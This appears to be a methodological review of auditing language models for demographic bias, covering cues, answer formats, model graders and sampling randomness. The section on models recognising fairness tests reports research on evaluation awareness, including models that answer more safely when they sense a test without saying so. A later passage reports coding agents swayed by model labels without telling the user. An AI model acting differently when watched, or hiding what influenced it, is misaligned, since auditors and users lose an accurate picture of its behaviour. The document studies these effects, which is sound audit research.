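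A stated identity is the least ambiguous cue, but few people state their race when asking a health question. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models. When the user stated an age, gender or race in the message, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. When a name appeared in the hidden instructions, the answers differed significantly in only one. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat the statement as a request to tailor the answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that an explicit label can also make models more cautious.

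### Comparing four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues started from 501 questions in which a user asks for advice on health, salary or law. In one, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. The models had to reply with yes, no or a dollar figure. Recombining the symptoms, jobs, legal problems and cities gave 14,440 base prompts, and adding the cues brought the total to 14.8 million.

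The table shows how many prompts used each kind of cue. The last two columns give the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black", rather than "White" or "Unknown", when asked to guess the user's race.

| Cue | How the prompt conveyed it | Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Memory note with a first name, from three lists | 8,664,000 | 5–11% | 9–36% |
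| Chat history | Earlier conversation by a real person, from two datasets | 5,776,000 | 0.1–2% | 0.2% |
| Stated identity | Memory note such as "User is a Black male" | 332,120 | 99% | 99% |
| Dialect | Request rewritten in African American English | 14,440 | 15% | 10% |

The third model, OLMo2 7B, recognised 65% of the stated identities and practically none of the other cues. The results do not directly describe a chat product, because OLMo2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small open models, and Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model, through the API with its reasoning switched off.

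For each base prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. They checked whether two cues for the same group moved the answers to the same prompts in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Names from different lists correlated at 0.99, and chat histories from different datasets at 0.92. Names correlated with stated identities at 0.84. Chat histories correlated with the other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect at about 0.49.

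The kind of cue changed the pattern of answers more than the group it signalled. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue stayed the same, while the shifts for the same group under different kinds of cue correlated at only 0.66.

Every shift subtracts the same no-cue answer, which came from one run per prompt for GPT-5.2 and three for each of the other models. Chance variation in that answer affects both sides of each comparison and raises the correlations. Extra noise lowers the dialect correlations, because the dialect answers also came from only one or three runs per prompt, whereas those for names were averaged over 100 names per race from each list. Noise probably doesn't explain why the chat histories matched other cues less well than one list of names matched another, since the histories had as many versions per prompt as the names.

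### How often one cue misleads

A high correlation does not rule out a constant gap between groups, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared averages. For each cue in each of the nine combinations of model and task, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In GPT-5.2's health advice, this ratio ranged from 0.993 to 1.077, depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight combinations.

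Some of these reversals involve small gaps. The salaries GPT-5.2 suggested for Black users ranged from 0.1% below to 1.8% above those for white users, depending on the cue.

To estimate how often an auditor using a single cue would reach the wrong verdict, the researchers gave each cue one of three verdicts in each combination: the answers favoured Black users, favoured white users or showed parity. They took the most common verdict as the reference and counted the verdicts that differed from it. For race, 23 of 71 verdicts differed (32.4%), and for gender, 14 of 62 (22.6%).

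Tonneau and colleagues say that a single-cue audit would get the direction of the gap wrong in these cases. That overstates the result, because a cue also counts as disagreeing if it shows parity when most cues show a gap, or a gap when most show parity. At most 32.4% of cues pointed the opposite way, and the share is probably lower.

The majority is also a questionable standard. The three name lists had nearly identical effects but were counted separately, so names made up three of the seven or eight votes on race. This helps explain why names rarely differed from the majority, while dialect did in six of the nine combinations. Weighting the cues by their precision gave the same overall rates, but that method also favours cues with many prompts, such as names.

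The small models do not account for the disagreement over race. By model, the published counts add up to 11 of 23 verdicts for GPT-5.2 (48%), 9 of 24 for OLMo2 (38%) and 3 of 24 for Llama (13%). For gender, the rates were 20%, 19% and 29%. Weeber and colleagues found similar instability across their seven models. Real chat histories produced significant group differences in nine of their 24 comparisons, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

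### Dialect and typing errors in a shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, by typing prompts into the mobile app. They used 30 questions that Amazon had suggested or reported receiving from customers, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" A rule-based program, Multi-VALUE, rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, and the standard American version served as the comparison.

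They crossed these six varieties with four levels of formality. The first left the text as it was, the second put it in lower case, the third also removed the punctuation, and the fourth added typing errors. This made 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts. They used a new account, cleared the chat history after every question, and submitted each prompt once because Rufus had consistently repeated its answers in trials.

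They marked each reply on two measures. A reply was *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or said that it lacked the information, and *incorrect* if it contained a factual error or failed to point to the relevant text on the product page. Rufus gave significantly more unsure replies to Indian and Singaporean English than to standard English. It gave significantly more incorrect replies to those two varieties and to African American English than to standard English.

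The clearest difference came from omitting the verb "to be", which is common in African American and Singaporean English, as in "This jacket machine washable?" For questions about a specific product, Rufus answered incorrectly in 25 of 36 cases when the verb was missing (69%) and in 6 of 108 when it was present (6%). When it failed, it typically searched for other products instead of answering the question. All 144 prompts are versions of six questions, so the gap could be quite different for other products.

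Harvey and colleagues also report that typing errors made the dialect gap worse. Among prompts with errors, those in Singaporean English got significantly more incorrect answers than those in standard English. But to show that the errors widened the gap, they would have to test the interaction between dialect and typing errors, and each variety had only 30 prompts with errors.

The rewriting program also left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, so the absence of a significant difference for that variety means little. Because no speaker of the dialects wrote the prompts, Harvey and colleagues describe their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it. Even so, the design revealed a fault that Amazon could fix, which a comparison of names could not have done.

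### What disagreement between cues means

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that models respond to particular names, grammatical forms and topics, and have no single response to race that an auditor could estimate. On this view, "the effect of race" is a misleading name for these separate responses. The best evidence comes from OLMo2, which never identified the writers of African American English as Black, although dialect shifted its answers more than those of the other two models. It recommended salaries 8% lower for prompts in African American English than for the same prompts in standard English.

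Abeliuk and colleagues expect different cues to produce different results, because some are more explicit and informative than others. They also think an audit should study the mix of meanings a name carries. A Chilean user called María Quispe signals both ethnicity and class whenever she gives her name, and an experiment that removed the class signal would isolate ethnicity better but be less realistic. On this view, an audit that uses names measures how a product responds to people with those names, and an audit that uses dialect measures how it responds to people who write that way, so their results can differ and both be correct.

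The second reading is more useful for auditing a product, since the people whom OLMo2 advised to ask for less would lose money whether or not the model had guessed their race. But it is useful only for cues that real users send. Few conversations contain a note such as "User is a Black male", so an audit based on such notes may measure a large effect that almost nobody experiences.

Under the first reading, an auditor cannot generalise from one cue to a whole group. Tonneau and colleagues accept that responses to separate signals can add up to a real gap between groups, depending on how often members of each group send them. To calculate that gap, an auditor would need to know how common each signal is among real users, but Abeliuk and colleagues point out that the large public collections of conversations lack demographic information.

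The difference also matters for fixing the problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger people discussed job searches more often, and that such conversations led to lower salary recommendations. Younger users can therefore receive lower recommendations even if the model never infers their age. Instructing the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

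### Choosing and pretesting cues

The cue should match the claim the auditor wants to make. For a claim about users with certain names, the name should reach the product as a real user's would, in the message or through the memory feature. Names should also suit the country. Abeliuk and colleagues used lists validated in Chile and warn that these may not work in other countries, even Spanish-speaking ones. Auditors should use several names per group and either match the groups on the social class their names suggest or vary class as a separate factor.

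Before the main experiment, the auditor can ask the model, in separate sessions, to guess the user's race, gender, class and country of birth. The auditor should allow "unknown" as an answer and use the actual prompts, because recognition depends on context. The models that Gaebler and colleagues tested usually recognised the intended group from a full job application. GPT-5.2 recognised it for at most 36% of the Black first names attached to a request for advice. A cue can fail this test and still change the answers, as the case of OLMo2 shows.

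Passing the test does not prove bias either. For an audit of peer review, *Prestige over merit* took four names per gender for each of four racial groups from validated lists, then checked that an OpenAI model wrote different career histories for them. This check confirms that the model reacts to the names, but does not show which of their meanings it reacts to. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's associations from its decisions. If a model links a surname to an elite university, it associates the name with status, but the auditor still has to test whether the name changes the model's decisions.

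The auditor should also compare the texts themselves. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, chat histories raised the reading level of the prompts by about five school grades, and the dialect lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Their dialect prompts combined 546 translated phrases. A native speaker checked every phrase for meaning, naturalness and added stereotypes, and corrected two.

An auditor can use control prompts to separate the effect of a group signal from the effect of its form. For a stated identity, the control might be a note of the same length that identifies the user only as American. For dialect, it might be standard English with the same typing errors, as in the Rufus audit. For chat histories, the auditor can compare people from different groups who began with the same question.

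An audit that makes a claim about a group needs at least two kinds of cue that the user belongs to it. The auditor should name the main kind before collecting data and report the result for each kind separately, because an average over all the cues depends on how many versions of each kind the auditor included.

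## The form of the question and the scoring of the answer

After choosing a cue, the auditor must decide whether to ask the product for a rating, a yes or no, a ranking, a sum of money or ordinary prose. This choice can reverse the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among several job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when judging candidates one at a time. The two tasks differed in the answer requested and the number of candidates shown, so the audit could not show which difference mattered.

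### What each format can detect

A yes-or-no answer reveals a gap only if the gap changes the decision. Suppose a model shortlists every applicant it would score at 60 or more out of 100, and would give the same résumé 72 under the name Jake and 68 under the name Jamal. It shortlists both, so the audit detects no gap. On a résumé near the cut-off, the same gap would keep Jamal off the shortlist, so an audit with yes-or-no answers needs borderline cases. Morla and colleagues ask for a hiring decision and a score from 0 to 100 in the same request, because two résumés can get the same decision but different scores. The score can detect smaller gaps, but the decision matters more to the applicant.

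A rating from 1 to 5 is finer than a yes or no, but it can show little difference between conditions if nearly every answer is a 4. Nearly identical ratings can also be mistaken for fairness. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports an apparent lack of bias that came from an inability to judge whether candidates suited the job. An auditor should therefore include strong and weak applications and check that the strong ones are rated higher.

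A ranking compares candidates directly, so a slight preference that rarely changes a rating can decide the order. The ranking does not show how far ahead the winner was. If the auditor forbids ties, the model has to put even identical applications in some order. *Beyond the Name* warns that forced choices, the order of the options and the lack of a way to abstain can produce patterns that look like bias.

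Readers can easily understand a gap measured in money, but the amounts depend heavily on the instructions. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among people requesting aid. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause typically received $165 more than those whose own choices had caused it. The gap rose to $280 when Lukk told the models to consider who would benefit most, and to $381 when Lukk asked who was most deserving.

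Asking for an explanation can also change the result. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on judging résumés. Asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, but it reduced bias in some models, and none of the four statistical tests of the overall direction was significant. Auditors are safest using the format that people use in practice and treating any other format as a separate test.

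### Ratings, rankings and money in one study

Lukk compared three formats using the same 600 short requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signalled one of four racial groups and one of two sexes. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in bundles of two, four or five, and divided $10,000 among the people in each bundle.

When the models rated requests individually, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 below, with an interval that just included zero, and Black claimants showed no difference. Only Asian claimants clearly went from scoring higher than white claimants to ranking below them, and all of these effects are small.

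In the money task, the visibility of the comparison mattered most. In a *transparent* bundle, the requests were identical except for the names. The typical model divided the money equally in every such bundle, although Grok 4.20 did so in only about a third of the bundles that varied race. In a *disguised* bundle, each name came with a different story. Lukk rotated names and stories so that, across the whole set, every group had every story equally often. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the disguised bundles that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

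Lukk concludes that audits with matched requests understate bias. That is plausible, but the size of the increase is uncertain because both figures average the 14 models' absolute gaps, which cannot cancel. Random scatter alone would therefore produce a positive average. Equal splitting removes this scatter along with any bias.

Lukk also gives three possible reasons for the equal splits. The models may have detected a test, learned to respond this way to prompts that resemble known bias tests, or simply treated equal claims equally.

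### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took 12 nameless profiles for each of hiring, lending and emergency triage from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, and combined every profile with the 40 names Lukk used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests.

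Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each combination of the three formats and three domains. With 36 tests at the usual 5% level, one or two would look significant by chance even if no model treated anyone differently, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the contrasts was significant after the correction. Their primary test was whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring differed between ratings and rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

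Black applicants may have a small advantage in the ratings. They scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half the gap that Lukk found. In triage, the difference was close to zero. A rough calculation from the published interval gives a p-value of about 0.003 for lending, but a single result out of 36 would need a p-value below about 0.0014 to pass the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage would fit their data.

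They then used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a margin fixed in advance. In all three domains, the tests ruled out an advantage in ratings as large as Lukk's 0.09 points, though only narrowly in hiring, where the data allowed an advantage of up to 0.084.

For rankings, their first hiring sample was too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions. After seeing that result, they increased the sample from 150 bundles to 750 and could exclude any gap larger than 0.052. They did not enlarge the samples for lending and triage, where the smallest gaps the design could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. A penalty of the size Lukk reported could therefore exist in either domain.

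The hiring result also does not rule out the one reversal that was clear in Lukk's study, where Asian claimants received a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions. The enlarged hiring test compared Black applicants with white ones, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the interval for the change between formats ran from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. A rough conversion of Lukk's figures gives a reversal of about 0.1, well inside that interval.

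Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. The rating advantage for Black claimants and the ranking penalty for Asian claimants were both in the same direction as in the published results, but both intervals included zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the aid requests may produce the effects, but do not identify what.

Their ranking instructions also differed from Lukk's in allowing ties. Some of Lukk's models gave tied ranks anyway, and Lukk coded those answers as invalid. Counting them as ties changed the Asian penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. This does not settle whether the ban on ties mattered, because most models followed it and ranked even identical requests one above another.

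### Planting a disparity

An audit may find no disparity because its method could not have detected one. To check this, the auditor can insert a *planted disparity*, a difference of known size, and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated the disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19, with intervals that excluded zero. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero.

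The check therefore shows that the analysis recovers large differences, but not that it can find differences as small as those in dispute, so Vohra and Ravikiran put more weight on the equivalence tests. Planting a disparity in the rankings also cannot show whether the models detected the names, which the study did not measure. To test more of the audit's steps, an auditor could secretly instruct a model to mark down one group and then run the complete audit on that model.

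### List position and a false gap

In the disguised bundles, the application listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This equals 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show that being listed first mattered more.

If an auditor always lists Jake before Jamal, the advantage of being first can look like bias in favor of Jake. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the names through the positions, as in a Latin square.

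They did make a similar mistake elsewhere, which they report in detail. To see whether the wording of the instructions mattered, they repeated part of the hiring test with new wordings. With one of these, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants. However, the program had assigned the names in a fixed cycle that lined up with the list of applications, so each application received only some of the names.

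For example, if a program assigns four names in turn to two applications, the first application always gets names one and three, and the second always gets names two and four. If only names one and three are distinctively Black, race and application are completely confounded.

In the hiring test, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, and those with white names averaged 3.39. The Black names were paired with weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by only −0.01 points. The gap also barely changed in a new run that gave every application an equal number of names from each group. An auditor can catch this imbalance before sending any prompts by counting how often each group appears with each application.

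### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a fairness test may be more careful than usual to treat the names equally, or may favour the group the auditor seems worried about. The audit then measures behaviour that real users never encounter. Comparing the responses to two names does not remove this error, because recognising the test can change the difference between the responses.

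Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of ranking bundle, each with four applications. They crossed two factors: whether the applications were nearly identical or differed in quality, and whether the names came from four racial groups or one. In bundles with nearly identical applications and names from one group, a hobby or neighbourhood varied instead. The *placebo* bundles assigned names from a single group to meaningless categories, to show how large a gap chance alone would produce.

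Each model then received its own earlier request in a new session and was asked what the request was for. In the forced-choice version, the model picked from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or bias. In the open version, it answered in its own words.

| Applications | What varied between candidates | Bundles tied | "Fairness test", forced choice | "Fairness test", open question |
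|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race signalled by name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Nearly identical | Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality (disguised) | Race signalled by name | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality (placebo) | Names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied nearly identical applications even when only a hobby differed, so a tie does not show that a model is hiding a racial preference or that it has none. The models also labeled almost all of these bundles as fairness tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of seeing nearly identical applications.

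The two questions give different results for the disguised bundles because the forced-choice list suggests an answer. A model that had not considered the purpose of the request could still find "a test of fairness" the most plausible option. The placebo bundles support this explanation, since models picked that option for 74% of them and none contained a racial comparison. A model may also recognise the test without mentioning it in an open answer, and Vohra and Ravikiran scored the open answers with a keyword rule that they had not validated. They treat the open rate as a lower bound on recognition and the forced-choice rate as an upper bound.

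The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes between models that mention a test unprompted and models that can identify one when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that even an accurate answer to a later question does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

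Newer studies disagree about how much a model's answers change when it recognises a test. Most of them concern safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, not the treatment of social groups. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that remarks in a model's written reasoning about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5.

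The effect of a remark about testing may depend on the kind of test it mentions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found, in its most closely matched comparison, that a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, while a remark about a capabilities test raised them by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

A model can also change its behaviour without writing anything about a test. The review describes an experiment in which models trained on documents about the design of evaluations gave safer answers but never mentioned being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way to find signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity and to strengthen or weaken them. The effects on behaviour varied in size and direction between models. An outside auditor cannot use this method on a closed product.

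None of this shows how much recognition distorts an audit of names. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, while recognition barely changed. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain that drop, but the test was exploratory and covered only one domain.

Auditors can still make a test less obvious. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format and context of prompts separately, and found that models often recognised tests by their benchmark-style formatting. When formatting was controlled for, one version of Gemma 2's score for recognising tests fell from 0.676 to 0.508, where 0.5 is guessing. Prompts should therefore look like real messages. Each session should also contain only one person's name. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a single application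 and asked the open question, essentially none called it a fairness test.

### Comparing answers in free text

Most users of chat products receive prose, which can differ in tone, detail or the options it mentions. If the answer contains a figure, the auditor can let the product write normally and extract the figure afterwards. Other differences need a judge, and scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow.

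In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model, GPT-4o, as the *grader*. They took the first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if each user had a different name. ChatGPT received the name through its memory feature or custom instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves. The grader then compared the answers in pairs.

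For gender, the grader received the request and two answers, but not which answer went to which name. It had to judge whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would.

Some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance even if names have no effect. To correct for this, Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, as Turner and colleagues did in their housing tests.

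Suppose a request for project ideas gets either an education project or an engineering project. If each comes up half the time whatever the user's name, the woman gets education and the man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 25%, so the net rate is zero. If women get the education project 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotyped pairing occurs in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and its reverse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which leaves a net rate of 20%. (These percentages are invented.)

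To check the grader, Eloundou and colleagues had people judge about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison. They used public conversations so that no outsiders had to read private ones.

| Judgement | Correlation with average human rating | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Black–white stereotype | 0.76 | 74.0% |
| Asian–white stereotype | 0.75 | 68.0% |
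| Hispanic–white stereotype | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |

The grader was a reasonable substitute for people on gender but a poor one on Hispanic stereotypes. The researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of the grader's scores, which tends to raise a correlation. Agreement may be lower on ordinary pairs, most of which hardly differ.

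On a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for open-ended writing. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the rates for every other model were below 1% on all tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and are now useful mainly as a historical baseline.

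The researchers also had the grader look for stylistic differences. It rated the answer given for the woman's name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The grader's ratings of simple language had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's ratings, so human readers might not notice this gap.

Outsiders can repeat the method but can't reproduce the results, because the users' messages are private. In the paper on its 2024 study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI published the hidden instructions it used and the text that presents a user's custom instructions to the model. An auditor can insert any name or profile into that text and send it through the API with prompts from the two public collections used in the study, LMSYS and WildChat.

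Outsiders could not fully reproduce the memory feature this way. In GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions, so an outside test with custom instructions would probably have found a lower rate than users with stored names experienced.

### Errors from a model grader

A grader can make mistakes without creating a false gap. Suppose it detects 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of the answers to one group and 20% of those to the other are harmful, it will report 12.5% and 20%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, because the measured gap equals

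true gap × (share of harmful answers detected − share of harmless answers flagged).

The grader also overstates the first group's rate by a quarter. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found a larger change when it replaced one model grader with another. The share of Gemini's answers graded unsafe rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference between two sets of prompts in the paper's factorial pilot fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The two graders agreed on 97.9% of judgements about whether Gemini had refused, but much less often on whether an answer was unsafe. Auditors can therefore reduce errors by asking the grader a question with a clear answer.

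The formula holds only if the grader is equally accurate for both groups. If the grader's input shows which group received each answer, its own bias can affect the result. When Eloundou and colleagues included the groups in their grader's input, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Its ratings also favoured one position in the pair, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

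Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Leakage* that an answer's label can affect whether an AI agent picks it. They asked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the researchers randomly labelled them as the work of four different models. Both agents more often chose answers attributed to more capable models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. If the labels had no effect, each would get about 25%. The agents never told the user that the labels had influenced them.

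The remedy is *blind grading*, which hides the labels from the grader. When Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the columns with questions and answers, the bias disappeared in both Claude Code and Codex. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked only for Claude Code. It is safer still for the auditor to delete the labels before grading.

In an audit of names, the labels can also appear in the chatbot's replies. A reply that begins "Hi Lakisha" reveals the cue to the grader, so Eloundou and colleagues replaced these names with a placeholder. They also analysed refusals separately, because the grader tended to call it a stereotype when the chatbot happened to refuse only one of the two users. If the user's message contains the cue, as when the cue is dialect, the auditor can give the grader a neutral version of the question.

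Some clues are part of the answer, so removing them would change what the auditor wants to judge. In one pair from the human check, a user had asked for a short biography of a book lover. The two answers were similar, but one used "she" and the other "he". On a scale from −1 to 1, the grader scored the pair 0.94 for harmful stereotyping, while people gave it an average of 0.10. Auditors who use a model grader should have people who aren't told the groups judge a sample of the same answers, and should check the grader's accuracy for each group separately.

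## Telling an effect from the product's own randomness

A chat product can answer the same prompt in different ways, so a difference between the answers for Jake and Jamal may have nothing to do with the name. To find out, the auditor has to measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens. The most likely one has a probability of 0.64, so the software picks a different one 36% of the time. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

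A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides each score z by the temperature T before the conversion:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In the example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.64 to 0.87. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually picks the most likely token every time at that setting.

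This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores can decide which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes, thinks hosted models vary mainly because the load on servers, and hence the batch size, changes.

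Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, isolated this cause on a private server. Eight programs running at once together sent 70 prompts, five times each, to an open model that always chose the most likely token. Under ordinary processing, the answer's text varied for 58 prompts and its conclusion varied for five. With software that makes each answer independent of the batch, all 350 answers matched the earlier ones exactly, though the run took 18% longer.

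Hidden routing and filters can also change the answer, and so can a timeout that triggers a fallback reply. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draw cannot control these or the content of a web page that the product looks up.

### What temperature zero can and cannot do

Many current models no longer accept a temperature of zero. Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud service. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected the setting, and the four Google combinations accepted it but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it. Its conclusion still changed within a day on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's API, but on none through Amazon's service.

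The task was to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a requirement. Ten of the 14 combinations changed their conclusion on at least one prompt within a single day. GPT-6 Astra did so on 6 of 70 prompts through OpenAI's API, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 11 through Anthropic's. Most of these prompts contained tens of thousands of characters, so the rates may not apply to a short request for advice.

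An auditor using the product's website cannot ask for temperature zero. The company's software sets the temperature in the request it sends to the model, and the user supplies only the message.

Temperature zero can also mislead an auditor who can set it. Suppose a one-word answer is "yes" with probability 0.49 for Jake and 0.51 for Jamal. Ordinary users would hardly notice the difference, but at temperature zero Jake would always get "no" and Jamal would always get "yes". If the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.40, both would always get "no", which would hide the difference. An audit of a product that samples its answers should therefore test sampled answers.

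### What a flip rate contains

The *flip rate* is the share of prompt pairs with different cues that get different answers. The *instability floor* is the share of pairs of identical prompts that get different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) derived the exact relation between the two for yes-or-no answers.

Let the product answer "yes" with probability p for Jake and q for Jamal, independently each time. Two answers to Jake's prompt differ if one is "yes" and the other "no", in either order, so his floor is 2p(1 − p). Jamal's is 2q(1 − q). One answer for each man differs with probability

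p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore

flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)².

With p = 0.30 and q = 0.40, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The flip rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46. The name changes the chance of a "yes" by 10 percentage points, but the flip rate is only 1 point above the average floor.

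A high flip rate therefore need not mean bias. If both men have a probability of 0.50, half of all pairs flip even though the name has no effect. A flip rate close to the floor does not show fairness either, since a 10-point gap would raise it only 1 point above the floor. With 1,000 pairs in the example, the standard error of the flip rate is about 1.6 points, which is larger than that difference. Comparing the two shares of "yes" directly has a standard error of about 2.1 points, against a gap of 10 points.

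The auditor also has to measure the floor for both names. If the probabilities are 0.70 for Jake and 0.80 for Jamal, Jake's floor is 0.42 but the flip rate is only 0.38. An auditor who measured Jake's floor alone would find fewer flips than expected from chance, even though the name affects the answer.

### Measuring the floor

To estimate a floor, the auditor sends an identical prompt R times and counts the "yes" answers, k. Each "yes" forms a differing pair with each "no", which makes k(R − k) differing pairs out of R(R − 1)/2. The estimate is

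k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2].

If three of ten answers are "yes", 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, a rate of 0.47. Putting the observed share of 0.30 into 2p(1 − p) gives 0.42, but that formula is too low on average, by a tenth when R is 10. The 45 pairs reuse the same ten answers, so they are not 45 independent observations. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios.

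The researchers applied the method to an AI agent that handled 16 invented patients from first assessment to final paperwork. The agent made six yes-or-no decisions about each patient, such as whether to admit them. The researchers ran every case ten times with the same patient description, then compared each decision between every two runs of the same case. With their main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7% (interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

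That average hides large differences between decisions. The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. A vague question can therefore make a product look random. All ten answers agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so all the instability came from the other 21.

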